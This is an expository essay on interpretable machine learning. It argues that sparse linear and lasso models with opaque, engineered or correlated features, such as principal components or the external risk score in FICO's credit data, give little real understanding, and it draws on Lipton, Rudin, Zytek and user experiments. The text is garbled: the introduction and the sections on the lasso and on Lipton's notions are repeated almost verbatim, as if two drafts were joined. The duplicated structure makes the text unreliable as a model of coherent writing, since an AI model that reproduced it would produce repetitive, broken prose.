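# Why a short model built on opaque or correlated features is not interpretable

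## What does it mean to call a short model interpretable?

Interpretable machine learning studies predictive models whose workings a person can follow. A predictive model takes facts about a case, such as a loan applicant, a patient or an apartment, and returns a number, such as a price or a probability. Some models contain millions of adjustable numbers and others fit on one line. Researchers commonly count the one-line models as interpretable because anybody can read them and check the arithmetic. For example, US law requires lenders to explain credit decisions, so the financial industry relies mainly on models simple enough to serve as their own explanation, as Wortman Vaughan and Wallach note in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*. It is harder to judge how much a person understands after reading such a model, and the answer depends a good deal on the model's inputs.

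### Coefficients, log-odds and the lasso

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

The inputs $x_j$ are the features and the numbers $\beta_j$ are their coefficients, or weights. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the output when every feature equals zero. Suppose a bank wants to predict whether a borrower will default, and uses three features with these (invented) coefficients:

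$$z = -4 + 0.8\,m + 0.03\,d - 0.1\,y$$

Here $m$ is the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year, $d$ is card debt as a percentage of the credit limit, and $y$ is years in the current job. For someone with two missed payments, debt at 40% of the limit and five years in the job, the sum is $-4 + 1.6 + 1.2 - 0.5 = -1.7$.

If the outcome were an amount of money, the sum would be the prediction. Default is a yes-or-no outcome, so a logistic model treats the sum as log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of default. The odds are therefore $e^{-1.7} \approx 0.18$, or about 18 defaults for every 100 repayments, and the probability is $0.18/1.18$, roughly 15%.

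The coefficient of 0.8 means that one more missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$ whatever the other features are. The change in probability depends on the starting probability. One more missed payment raises our applicant's probability from 15% to 29%, but raises it from 0.9% to 2.0% for an applicant with no missed payments, debt at 10% of the limit and ten years in the job. The size of a coefficient also depends on the units. If the bank records debt as a fraction instead of a percentage, the debt coefficient changes from 0.03 to 3 and every prediction stays the same.

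A real bank might hold 300 facts about each applicant. A dense model gives all 300 a nonzero coefficient, and a sparse model sets most of them to zero. Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright (2015), in *Statistical Learning with Sparsity*, describe a sparse model as much easier to estimate and interpret than a dense one. The usual way to get one is the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. In lecture slides, Tibshirani (2019) writes the problem as follows (with $t$ here for the budget):

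$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j |\beta_j| \le t$$

The lasso chooses the linear model with the smallest squared prediction error on the data among all those whose coefficients' absolute values sum to at most $t$. An equivalent version, which Guestrin (2014) uses in his teaching slides, removes this limit and adds a penalty of $\lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$ to the error.

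The case of a single feature shows why the lasso can set coefficients to exactly zero. Let $a$ be the coefficient that fits the data best without a penalty, and choose $b$ to minimise $\frac{1}{2}(b-a)^2 + \lambda|b|$. Moving $b$ slightly from zero towards $a$ lowers the error at a rate of $|a|$ and raises the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$. If $|a|$ is no larger than $\lambda$, $b$ stays at zero. Otherwise, $b$ is $a$ moved towards zero by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an $a$ of 0.3 becomes 0 and an $a$ of 2 becomes 1.5. Ridge regression penalises $b^2$ instead, and because that penalty barely rises near zero, it shrinks coefficients without removing any. Analysts usually put all features on a common scale before running the lasso, because the penalty depends on the size of each coefficient, which depends on the feature's units.

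In the abstract of *Regression shrinkage and selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) wrote that the method tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero and "hence gives interpretable models". Later papers also link sparsity to interpretability. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends sparse models because a person can more easily follow how they reach a result. Its standard example is the lasso, which can pick a handful of gene-expression levels from thousands and return a linear risk score. In the physical sciences, Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, tabulated 16 papers on software that searches data for compact equations. All 16 treated sparsity as a mark of interpretability. Eight also relied on the reader's ability to see how the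 output behaves over a wide range of inputs, and only two on knowledge of the physical mechanism.

### Lipton's three notions of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) challenged the claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. He distinguished three properties that people conflate when they call a model "transparent".

Simulatability means that a person can take a model's inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns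 the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training reaches a unique solution, as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Nobody could prove this for deep networks when Lipton wrote.

If the lasso cuts the bank's model from 300 features to three, simulatability improves most, because a person can work through the model in half a minute instead of an afternoon. Algorithmic transparency does not improve, since the theory of the 300-feature fit was already well understood. Decomposability improves very little. The reader has fewer column headings to look up, but "missed payments" means the same in both models, and "X_114" is just as opaque among three features as among 300. Lipton also places the usual claim for the lasso under simulatability, and I know of no step in that claim that would extend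 it to the other two properties.

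## What does it mean to call a short model interpretable?

Interpretable machine learning studies predictive models whose workings a person can follow. A predictive model takes facts about a case (a loan applicant, a patient, an apartment) and returns a number such as a price or a probability. Some models contain millions of adjustable numbers and others fit on one line. Researchers commonly call the one-line models interpretable because anybody can read them and check the arithmetic. For example, US law requires lenders to explain credit decisions, and Wortman Vaughan and Wallach note in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that the financial industry therefore relies mainly on models simple enough to serve as their own explanation. How much a person understands after reading a one-line model is harder to judge, and depends a good deal on which facts the model uses.

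### Coefficients, log-odds and the lasso

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

The inputs $x_j$ are the features and the numbers $\beta_j$ are their coefficients, or weights. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the output when every feature equals zero. Suppose a bank wants to predict whether a borrower will default, and uses three features with these (invented) coefficients:

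$$z = -4 + 0.8\,m + 0.03\,d - 0.1\,y$$

Here $m$ is the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year, $d$ is card debt as a percentage of the credit limit, and $y$ is years in the current job. For someone with two missed payments, debt at 40% of the limit and five years in the job, the sum is $-4 + 1.6 + 1.2 - 0.5 = -1.7$.

Default is a yes-or-no outcome, so a logistic model treats the sum, $-1.7$, as the log-odds of default, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of default. The odds are therefore $e^{-1.7} \approx 0.18$, or about 18 defaults for every 100 repayments, which gives a probability of $0.18/1.18$, roughly 15%.

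The coefficient of 0.8 means that one more missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$ whatever the other features are. The change in probability depends on the starting probability. This applicant goes from 15% to 29%, while an applicant with no missed payments, debt at 10% of the limit and ten years in the job goes from 0.9% to 2.0%. The size of a coefficient also depends on the units. If the bank records debt as a fraction instead of a percentage, its coefficient changes from 0.03 to 3 and every prediction stays the same.

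A real bank might hold 300 facts about each applicant. A dense model gives all 300 a nonzero coefficient, and a sparse model sets most of them to zero. Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright (2015), in *Statistical Learning with Sparsity*, describe a sparse model as much easier to estimate and interpret than a dense one. The usual way to get one is the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. In lecture slides, Tibshirani (2019) writes the problem as follows (with $t$ here for the budget):

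$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j |\beta_j| \le t$$

The lasso chooses the linear model with the smallest squared prediction error on the data, among those whose coefficients have absolute values that sum to at most $t$. An equivalent version, which Guestrin (2014) uses in his teaching slides, replaces this limit with a penalty of $\lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$ added to the error.

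A single feature shows why the lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Let $a$ be the coefficient that fits the data best without a penalty, and let $b$ minimise $\frac{1}{2}(b-a)^2 + \lambda|b|$. Moving $b$ slightly from zero towards $a$ lowers the error at a rate of $|a|$ and raises the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$. If $|a|$ is no larger than $\lambda$, $b$ stays at zero. Otherwise, $b$ equals $a$ shrunk towards zero by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $a = 0.3$ gives $b = 0$ and $a = 2$ gives $b = 1.5$. Ridge regression penalises $b^2$ instead, which adds almost nothing near zero, so it shrinks coefficients without removing any. Analysts usually put all features on a common scale before they run the lasso, because the penalty depends on the size of each coefficient, which depends on the feature's units.

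In the abstract of *Regression shrinkage and selection via the Lasso* (1996), Tibshirani writes that the method tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero and "hence gives interpretable models". Later work has kept this link between sparsity and interpretability. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends sparse models because a person can more easily follow how they reach a prediction. Its canonical example is the lasso, which can pick a handful of gene-expression levels from a large set and return a linear risk score. In the physical sciences, Rowan and Doostan's *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) tabulates 16 papers on software that searches data for compact equations. All 16 used sparsity as a mark of interpretability. Eight also relied on the reader's ability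 to see how the output behaves over a wide range of inputs, and only two on knowledge of the physical mechanism.

### Lipton's three notions of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) challenged the claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. He distinguished three properties that people conflate when they call a model "transparent".

A whole model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. A model is decomposable if each of its parts, meaning each input, parameter and calculation, has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree might cover all patients with diastolic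 blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training arrives at a unique solution, as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Nobody could prove this for deep networks when Lipton wrote.

If the lasso cuts the bank's model from 300 features to three, the main improvement is in simulatability, because a reader can work through a prediction in half a minute instead of an hour. Lipton also ties the usual claim that lasso models are more interpretable to simulatability. Algorithmic transparency does not improve, since the theory of the 300-feature fit was already well understood. Decomposability improves very little. The reader has fewer column headings to look up, but "missed payments" means the same in both models, and "X_114" is just as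 opaque in the shorter one.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They classed linear and lasso models as decomposable because each feature has one number whose size and sign directly show its contribution. By their definition, a model is decomposable if a person can analyse its components independently. This omits Lipton's requirement that the inputs themselves be meaningful. A linear model on 300 unexplained columns meets their definition as easily as the three-feature one, so sparsity doesn't affect the result either. Yet when they discuss trade-offs, they do consider the number of terms, saying that polynomial terms make a lasso model less transparent because there are so many of them.

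How much simulatability helps a model's users is an empirical question. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested it in pre-registered experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. As Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe the set-up, laypeople from a crowdsourcing site estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. Each participant guessed the model's output, then saw it and gave their own price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same outputs. People who had two features and visible weights were best at guessing the output, but they did not follow the model more closely where that would have helped them. Visible weights also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to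 look at. A professional valuer might have used the weights better. Opaque inputs do not explain the result, because the features of an apartment have plain meanings.

### A short opaque formula and a long plain one

Simulatability and decomposability can come apart completely. Take a card company's formula for the log-odds that a payment is fraudulent:

$$z = -2 + 1.5\,A - 0.8\,B + 0.6\,C$$

The company computes $A$, $B$ and $C$ from its transaction records by a method it does not publish. For a payment with $A = 1$, $B = 0.5$ and $C = 2$, the sum is 0.3 and the probability of fraud is about 57%. Anyone with a calculator can repeat this calculation for any payment, so the model is simulatable. But it is not decomposable, because no outsider can explain what a high $A$ means or why it should count against a customer.

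A model can be too long to work through by hand and still have terms that are easy to understand. Suppose a shop that sells 4,000 products calculates the value of its stock. The features are the numbers of units on the shelves, and the coefficients are the prices. At ten seconds a product, working out the total by hand takes more than eleven hours, which few people would call reasonable. Yet each term is clear, because if a bar of soap costs 1.20, one more bar adds 1.20 to the total. The coefficients are unusually clean here because the total is an accounting identity. If an analyst fitted a model to 4,000 overlapping features, the inputs would be plain but the weights would be much less trustworthy.

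Lipton qualifies the praise of linear models in two ways. First, decomposability requires inputs that a person can interpret individually, which in his view disqualifies models with highly engineered or anonymous features. Second, any family of models can lose simulatability as its models grow. He denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and says that a sufficiently large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a linear model on 10,000 features has 10,001 parameters, while a network with four inputs, three hidden units and one output has 19, few enough for a patient person to compute its output on paper.

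Lipton also sees a trade-off between algorithmic transparency and decomposability. Deep networks tend to take raw or lightly processed data, whereas linear models often need heavily hand-engineered features to predict as well. He cites his own work on clinical records, where linear models came near a neural network's performance only with such features. The comparison slightly overstates the network's decomposability. Its inputs may be intuitive, but Lipton's definition also requires intuitive parameters and calculations, which the hidden units of a deep network rarely have.

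### What are the units of an explanation?

A short formula can be opaque, so counting its terms is not enough to judge whether it is interpretable. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks. A chunk might be a raw feature, a derived feature that experts already have a word for, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases, or a prototype, a typical example against which the model compares new cases. They ask how many chunks a person can handle, whether that number depends on the kind of chunk, and how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes. They offer these as hypotheses to test by experiment, and object to assuming that a class of models, such as sparse linear models, is interpretable and then only optimising within that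 class. They also suggest that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts the experts already know to a smaller, more opaque one.

In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) give sparsity a larger role than Lipton does and treat it as separate from simulatability. An analyst who believes that only a few signals drive the outcome may impose sparsity, then take the surviving features as meaningfully related to the outcome and interpret the size and direction of their coefficients. But if small changes to the data change which features survive, the analyst should not interpret the coefficients at all. Correlated features are a common cause of this instability.

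Their scheme separates the choice of features from the choice of model. In one of their cases, researchers detecting cloud over Arctic ice worked with climate scientists to design three simple features, and a simple classifier using them was accurate and easy to audit. In another, an algorithm broke down images of gene activity in fruit-fly embryos into 21 recurring patterns, which biologists could recognise as regions that precede organs. Both sets of features are engineered, the second by a machine, which softens Lipton's exclusion. Engineering makes a feature opaque when it no longer matches anything the audience can name, but it can also turn raw data into features the audience recognises. The pathways and prognostic factors in the medical example above are useful to an oncologist but opaque to most patients.

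Rowan and Doostan doubt that a short formula is interpretable even when its variables have plain names. In their thought experiment, software finds that the end of a loaded beam moves by $u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$, where $F$ is the force. An engineer recognises ordinary elastic bending in the $F$ term and a stiffening effect in the $F^2$ term. She also sees that beyond $F = \lambda_1/2\lambda_2$ the formula predicts that the beam bends less under a heavier load, and dismisses that range as an artefact. If $F$ is instead hours of study and $u$ a test score, the names are still plain, but the reader no longer knows what the two terms represent, or whether the downturn is exhaustion or an artefact. Rowan and Doostan propose calling an equation interpretable only if it follows from basic physical principles or is an empirical part of a model that does. This standard suits mechanics, but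 in lending or medicine, where there is seldom anything comparable to derive a formula from, it would rule out nearly every model in use.

### Five things a reader may want from a formula

People who disagree about whether a short model is interpretable often want different things from it. The bank's three-term formula shows how much their aims can differ.

- To compute its output. This takes few terms and simple arithmetic, and the fraud formula in $A$, $B$ and $C$ does as well as any other. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a direct test, forward simulation, in which people get an explanation and an input and have to produce the model's output.
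- To know which features matter. The reader takes the presence of missed payments as a sign that they are related to default, and the absence of, say, age as a sign that it is not. For this the selection has to be stable. Comparing the sizes of coefficients also requires comparable units, as the change from 0.03 to 3 showed.
- To know their direction. The sign on years in the job is negative, so the formula gives a lower risk to the longer-serving of two applicants who match on missed payments and debt. It compares only people who match on the other listed features, and a different list can give a different sign, as Lipton notes of flu risk and vaccination.
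- To know what an intervention would do. Changing an input certainly changes the output, but whether it changes the outcome is a question about borrowers. Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while they go on spending as before. If the applicant above has the limit doubled, $d$ falls from 40 to 20 and the predicted risk from 15% to 9%, with the same debt and the same income. Murdoch and colleagues accordingly keep causal inference apart from interpretable machine learning, whose findings can suggest causes for an experiment to test.
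- To know what the features are. A reader who has this can notice that a coefficient is absurd, or that a harmless-looking column records something the bank may not lawfully use. A reader of $1.5A - 0.8B + 0.6C$ cannot even tell whether $A$ is a fact about the payment or a note that an investigator added after the fraud came to light.

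## Can a reader understand a short formula whose inputs have no plain meaning?

The card company in the fraud example hid the meaning of $A$, $B$ and $C$ on purpose. More often, inputs become opaque by accident while analysts prepare data for a model. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) drew on machine-learning projects in five fields and concluded that models, including regression models with simple formulas, are "only as interpretable as their features".

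### How data preparation makes features opaque

The simplest case is a column whose name is a code, such as x12. Zytek and colleagues give the example of M_miss_DOB, which means "mother is missing date of birth". A data dictionary solves this problem for readers who have one.

Ratios and interactions can have plain names and still be hard to reason about. Card debt at 50% of the limit describes both someone who owes 500 on a limit of 1,000 and someone who owes 10,000 on a limit of 20,000, and the formula adds the same amount for both. An interaction is a feature made by multiplying two others. Suppose the bank adds the term $0.01\,m\,d$ to its default formula, where $m$ is missed payments and $d$ is debt as a percentage of the limit. One more missed payment then adds $0.8 + 0.01d$ to the log-odds, which is 0.9 for a borrower at 10% of the limit and 1.7 for one at 90%. The 0.8 is now the effect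 only for a borrower with no card debt, which a reader could easily miss.

Analysts usually standardise features to put them on a common scale, subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Zytek and colleagues give an example from a dataset on patches of forest in Colorado, where elevations of 3,179, 3,123 and 2,157 metres become 0.784, 0.584 and −2.87. A reader can't tell how high a patch at −2.87 is without knowing that the average is about 2,960 metres and the standard deviation about 280 (both worked out from the three pairs above). Each coefficient then gives the change in output per standard deviation of its feature, so two banks with the same formula in the original units will report different standardised weights if their customers' features have different standard deviations.

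Binning replaces a number with a range. If software cuts elevation into bands of equal width, 2,525 to 3,192 metres becomes "medium", a label that doesn't correspond to anything in the forest. Ecologists' zones, such as foothills and subalpine, are also bins, but a forester knows what grows in them. Binning loses the exact elevation, whereas a standardised elevation can be converted back to metres using the average and standard deviation.

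### Expanding a two-term formula on principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces a set of columns with new ones, called components, each a weighted sum of all the old columns. The weights are called loadings, and their squares add up to 1 within each component. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from case to case, and the second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Analysts use PCA to compress many overlapping columns into a few.

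Suppose the bank has four facts about each borrower: missed payments $m$, card debt $d$, years in the current job $y$ and years at the current address $a$. In this invented data, $m$ and $d$ have a correlation of 0.6, as do $y$ and $a$, and every other pair has a correlation of −0.2. If primes mark the standardised columns, the first two components are

$$P_1 = 0.5\,m' + 0.5\,d' - 0.5\,y' - 0.5\,a'$$

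$$P_2 = 0.5\,m' + 0.5\,d' + 0.5\,y' + 0.5\,a'$$

Together they account for 80% of the variance in the four columns. The bank then fits a model with two terms:

$$z = -1.5 + 0.9\,P_1 + 0.3\,P_2$$

Anyone who has $P_1$ and $P_2$ can compute $z$ in a few seconds. But each of them contains all four facts, and calculating them also takes the average and standard deviation of every column. Say these are 0.5 and 1 for missed payments, 30 and 20 for debt, 6 and 5 for years in the job, and 8 and 6 for years at the address. Substituting them gives

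$$z = -1.94 + 0.6\,m + 0.03\,d - 0.06\,y - 0.05\,a$$

For an applicant with two missed payments, debt at 40% of the limit, five years in their job and two at their address, $P_1$ is 1.6 and $P_2$ is 0.4. Both formulas then give $z = 0.06$, a default probability of about 51%.

The two-term formula depends on 19 numbers (an intercept, two weights, eight loadings, four averages and four standard deviations), while the expanded one has five. The expanded formula has more terms but is easier to understand, because each coefficient belongs to one fact about the borrower. For a bank with 300 columns, neither version would be easy to understand, because the two-term formula would contain 600 loadings and the expanded one would have 300 terms. Running the lasso on the components would not help much, since dropping a component removes a term but normally leaves every original column in use.

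The weights on the components are also hard to interpret. A reader might call $P_1$ "instability", because it is high for people with missed payments, high debt and short stays in their job and home. $P_2$ is high for people with missed payments, high debt and long stays in their job and home. Its weight of 0.3 is the difference in the model's output between two applicants with the same $P_1$, one of whom has 0.5 more missed payments, 10 points more debt, 2.5 more years in the job and 3 more years at the address. I can't think of a lending decision where that comparison would be useful.

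### A risk score among the inputs of a credit model

The expansion works because the bank knows its own loadings. The bank can't expand a feature that is the output of somebody else's model unless that model's owner publishes the formula. A well-known credit dataset appears to contain such a feature.

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the dominant US credit score, launched an Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) describes the data as covering 10,459 customers who asked for a line of credit on their home. The task is to predict whether a customer was ever more than 90 days overdue within 24 months, using 23 features from anonymised credit-bureau records. Most of the features are things a credit bureau counts, such as months since the oldest account opened or the number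 of recent inquiries, but one is called ExternalRiskEstimate.

The feature is very likely the output of another scoring model. Its name suggests a risk score from an outside source, and researchers have used it in ways that fit that reading. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) describes it as "credit score–like". *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) lists it among the features that an applicant is not free to change. In the model from *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), a value of 63 or lower adds 1.799 points towards default and a value above 80 subtracts 1.094, so high values are good, as with a credit score.

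ExternalRiskEstimate may summarise much of what the other 22 columns record if it is built like an ordinary FICO score. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) gives the make-up of a FICO score as 35% payment history, 30% amounts owed, 15% length of credit history, 10% new credit and 10% credit mix. Nobody outside the company that produced ExternalRiskEstimate can check whether it uses similar weights.

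Published short models for this dataset rely on ExternalRiskEstimate to different degrees. Chen and colleagues sort the 23 features into ten small sub-models and combine their outputs. One sub-model uses only ExternalRiskEstimate, and in it, moving from the best band to the worst multiplies the odds of default by about 18. Chen and colleagues also generate short rules that summarise the model's behaviour. One rule covers 700 people whose ExternalRiskEstimate is below 63 and who use more than 73% of their revolving credit, all of whom the model rates as high risk. One of that rule's two conditions is therefore based on the output of another model. The feature doesn't dominate every case, though, and for one applicant in their demonstration, the two most important sub-models concern late payments and the age of accounts.

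*AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes a software toolkit, reports a much shorter model for the same data, with two rules of three conditions each. Its accuracy is 72%, against about 74% for the best models of any kind. *Consumer-Driven Explanations* used the same rule-learning algorithm but first removed ExternalRiskEstimate because it "was causing explanations to be more opaque", so the rules presumably used that feature when it was available. The algorithm still found a simple rule set with good accuracy without it, so the opaque feature may have added little accuracy.

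The two-rule model won first place for the highest score in FICO's empirical evaluation. According to *AI Explainability 360*, the judges tested simulatability by giving data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asking them to work out what the model would predict. A data scientist can check whether ExternalRiskEstimate is above some threshold without knowing where the number came from, so an opaque input could not lower the model's score.

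Opaque inputs make explanations even less useful to the applicant. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) produced advice of the form "you would have got a good score if X had been different". In one case, the applicant would have succeeded if ExternalRiskEstimate had been 72 "rather than -9". *TIP* (2017) explains that −9 is a code for having no credit history on file, not a very low score. Even with the code explained, the applicant learns only that a better external risk estimate would have improved the model's own risk estimate.

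### Rudin's definition of interpretability

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop the ten-part credit model, is a prominent defender of short models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for decisions such as bail or parole, organisations should use models that people can understand directly instead of a black box with an explanation added afterwards. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of past offences, and is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts that takes more than 130 factors.

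Rudin says that interpretability is specific to a domain and that no all-purpose definition, such as one based on length, can exist. Usually, an interpretable model is one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. For example, a credit model might have to give a higher risk to an applicant with more missed payments, all else equal. Sparsity is another possible constraint. It often suits structured data, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, but it makes no sense for the pixels of a photograph.

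Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, write that sparsity often serves as a measure of interpretability for tabular data "where the features are meaningful". They define tabular data as data in which each feature is a meaningful predictor by itself. They ask whether anybody would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. They also don't think more sparsity is always better. For loan decisions, they suggest combining several small models, on matters such as length of credit and history of default, into a larger one.

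On this view, the two-term formula in $P_1$ and $P_2$ is not interpretable, as Rudin and her colleagues' reasons for wanting sparsity show. They say a short model makes it easier to catch typing errors, troubleshoot and ask how the prediction would change if one input changed. A loan officer will notice if a 30-year-old applicant has supposedly spent 45 years in the same job. If the same error changes $P_2$ from 0.4 to 4.4, the officer may see that the number is unusual but can't tell which of the four facts is wrong. And $P_2$ can't change unless at least one of those facts changes, and all of them affect $P_1$ as well.

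In response to the objection that opaque features may predict better, Rudin says that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well when structured data have meaningful features. She reports that in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, whereas interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. The most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features that her team developed over many rounds. This is one project described by a participant, but it fits Lipton's experience of clinical records. In both cases, people had to work on the inputs to get a simple model that predicted well. Rudin acknowledges that this takes effort and says that domain experts have to help construct the features.

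ExternalRiskEstimate is an awkward case for Rudin's position. She counts a formula as a black box if it is proprietary or too complicated to understand, and says that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. A commercial credit score is a black box by the same definition. Yet Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, say that each of the 23 features in the FICO data "is itself interpretable". The best defence is that interpretability depends on the audience. Loan officers have worked with credit scores for years and know roughly how borrowers at each level behave, so the score is as familiar to them as a blood-pressure reading is to a doctor. I think this defence works for the loan officer but not for the rejected applicant, who wants to know what went into the score.

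### What users found confusing in the field

The dispute over ExternalRiskEstimate is about what makes a feature "meaningful". Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers published since 2015 that mention interpretable features, and only 30 offered any definition or measure. Seven of those 30 counted a feature as interpretable if humans had chosen it, or if it resembled one they would choose. The team's own projects convinced them that this was not enough to make a feature interpretable.

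In one example, social workers decided which reports of possible child abuse to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20, produced by a lasso model with more than 400 features. People had picked the features by hand and described them in ordinary English, and the social workers could see how much each one contributed to the score. Most of their confusion and distrust still concerned the features. Some wording was awkward, as in "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Other features were clear but seemed to have nothing to do with abuse. When the tool showed that two parents with missing dates of birth lowered the risk, one expert said they "can't imagine" that this was protective. Cutting the model to five features would not have answered that objection if the dates of birth had been among the five.

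Zytek and colleagues therefore split interpretability into several properties. The table gives the ones that matter most to a reader.

| Property | A feature has it if | Example of a feature without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | its name uses words or codes the user knows | x12 |
| Human-worded | its description is phrased as the user would phrase it | "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | it refers to a real-world quantity the user can reason about | the logarithm of humidity |
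| Meaningful | the user has reason to believe it is related to the outcome | parents' missing dates of birth, for the risk of abuse |
| Trackable | the user can trace it to the raw data behind it | a sensor reading that software filled in without marking it |
| Simulatable | the user can recompute it from the raw data | "test grade over time", which could be a slope or a difference |

Zytek's simulatability applies to a single feature, whereas Lipton's applies to a whole model. Anyone who has the loadings, averages and standard deviations can compute $P_1$, so it is simulatable in Zytek's sense, but it is not understandable. ExternalRiskEstimate is roughly the reverse for a loan officer, who knows what a risk score is but can't recompute this one.

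Developers need a feature to have other properties. It has to predict the outcome and be in a format the model accepts. In an invented example about the top speed of cars, the column x12 has both of these properties but none of the first four in the table. Standardised horsepower is readable and meaningful, but less understandable than plain horsepower.

People in different jobs need features with different properties. Security analysts looking for infected computers preferred the raw network logs to features computed from them, because they had to investigate the web domains a machine had contacted. Six clinicians with a mean of 17.5 years of experience found some averages over time less useful than the original signals, such as a patient's pulse. Instructors of online courses benefited from abstract features such as "participation", which combines several measures of activity.

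This evidence comes from the team's own projects, without a controlled comparison. The team also warns that translating features for the reader can mislead. In a model of reoffending, for example, a developer could hide the effect of race by folding it into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". If analysts allow only features that experts already find meaningful, they can't use the model to find a real pattern that the experts didn't expect.

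### Experiments on people using short models

The apartment-price study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues is a controlled test of what a short formula does for its users when every input has a plain meaning. It consisted of four experiments. In the first, about 250 people used each of the four versions of the model, and another 250 or so had no model. The two-feature model was

$$\text{price} = -260{,}000 + 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet}$$

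The eight-feature model kept these weights and added six more features, such as the monthly maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Participants in every group could see all eight facts about each apartment.

People with two features and visible weights were the best at guessing the model's output, by a margin of about 12 times its standard error ($p < 0.001$). They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with eight features and hidden weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely ($p = 0.5$). Their own estimates were less accurate as a result, since on ordinary apartments participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

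To test whether people noticed the formula's mistakes, the researchers used apartments with too many bathrooms. The formula gives \$1,516,000 for an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, because it adds as much for a third bathroom as for the first. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not ($p = 0.003$). The groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model overpriced by \$541,000.

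The other three experiments tested possible explanations:

- With 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, the results were much the same, so unfamiliar New York prices were not the cause.
- In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own price before they saw any model. Visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting the mistakes. People with two features and visible weights also moved no further towards the model's price than people with eight features and hidden weights ($p = 0.2$).
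- The last experiment gave 800 people the two-feature model, and half of them saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model. With it, there was no significant difference.

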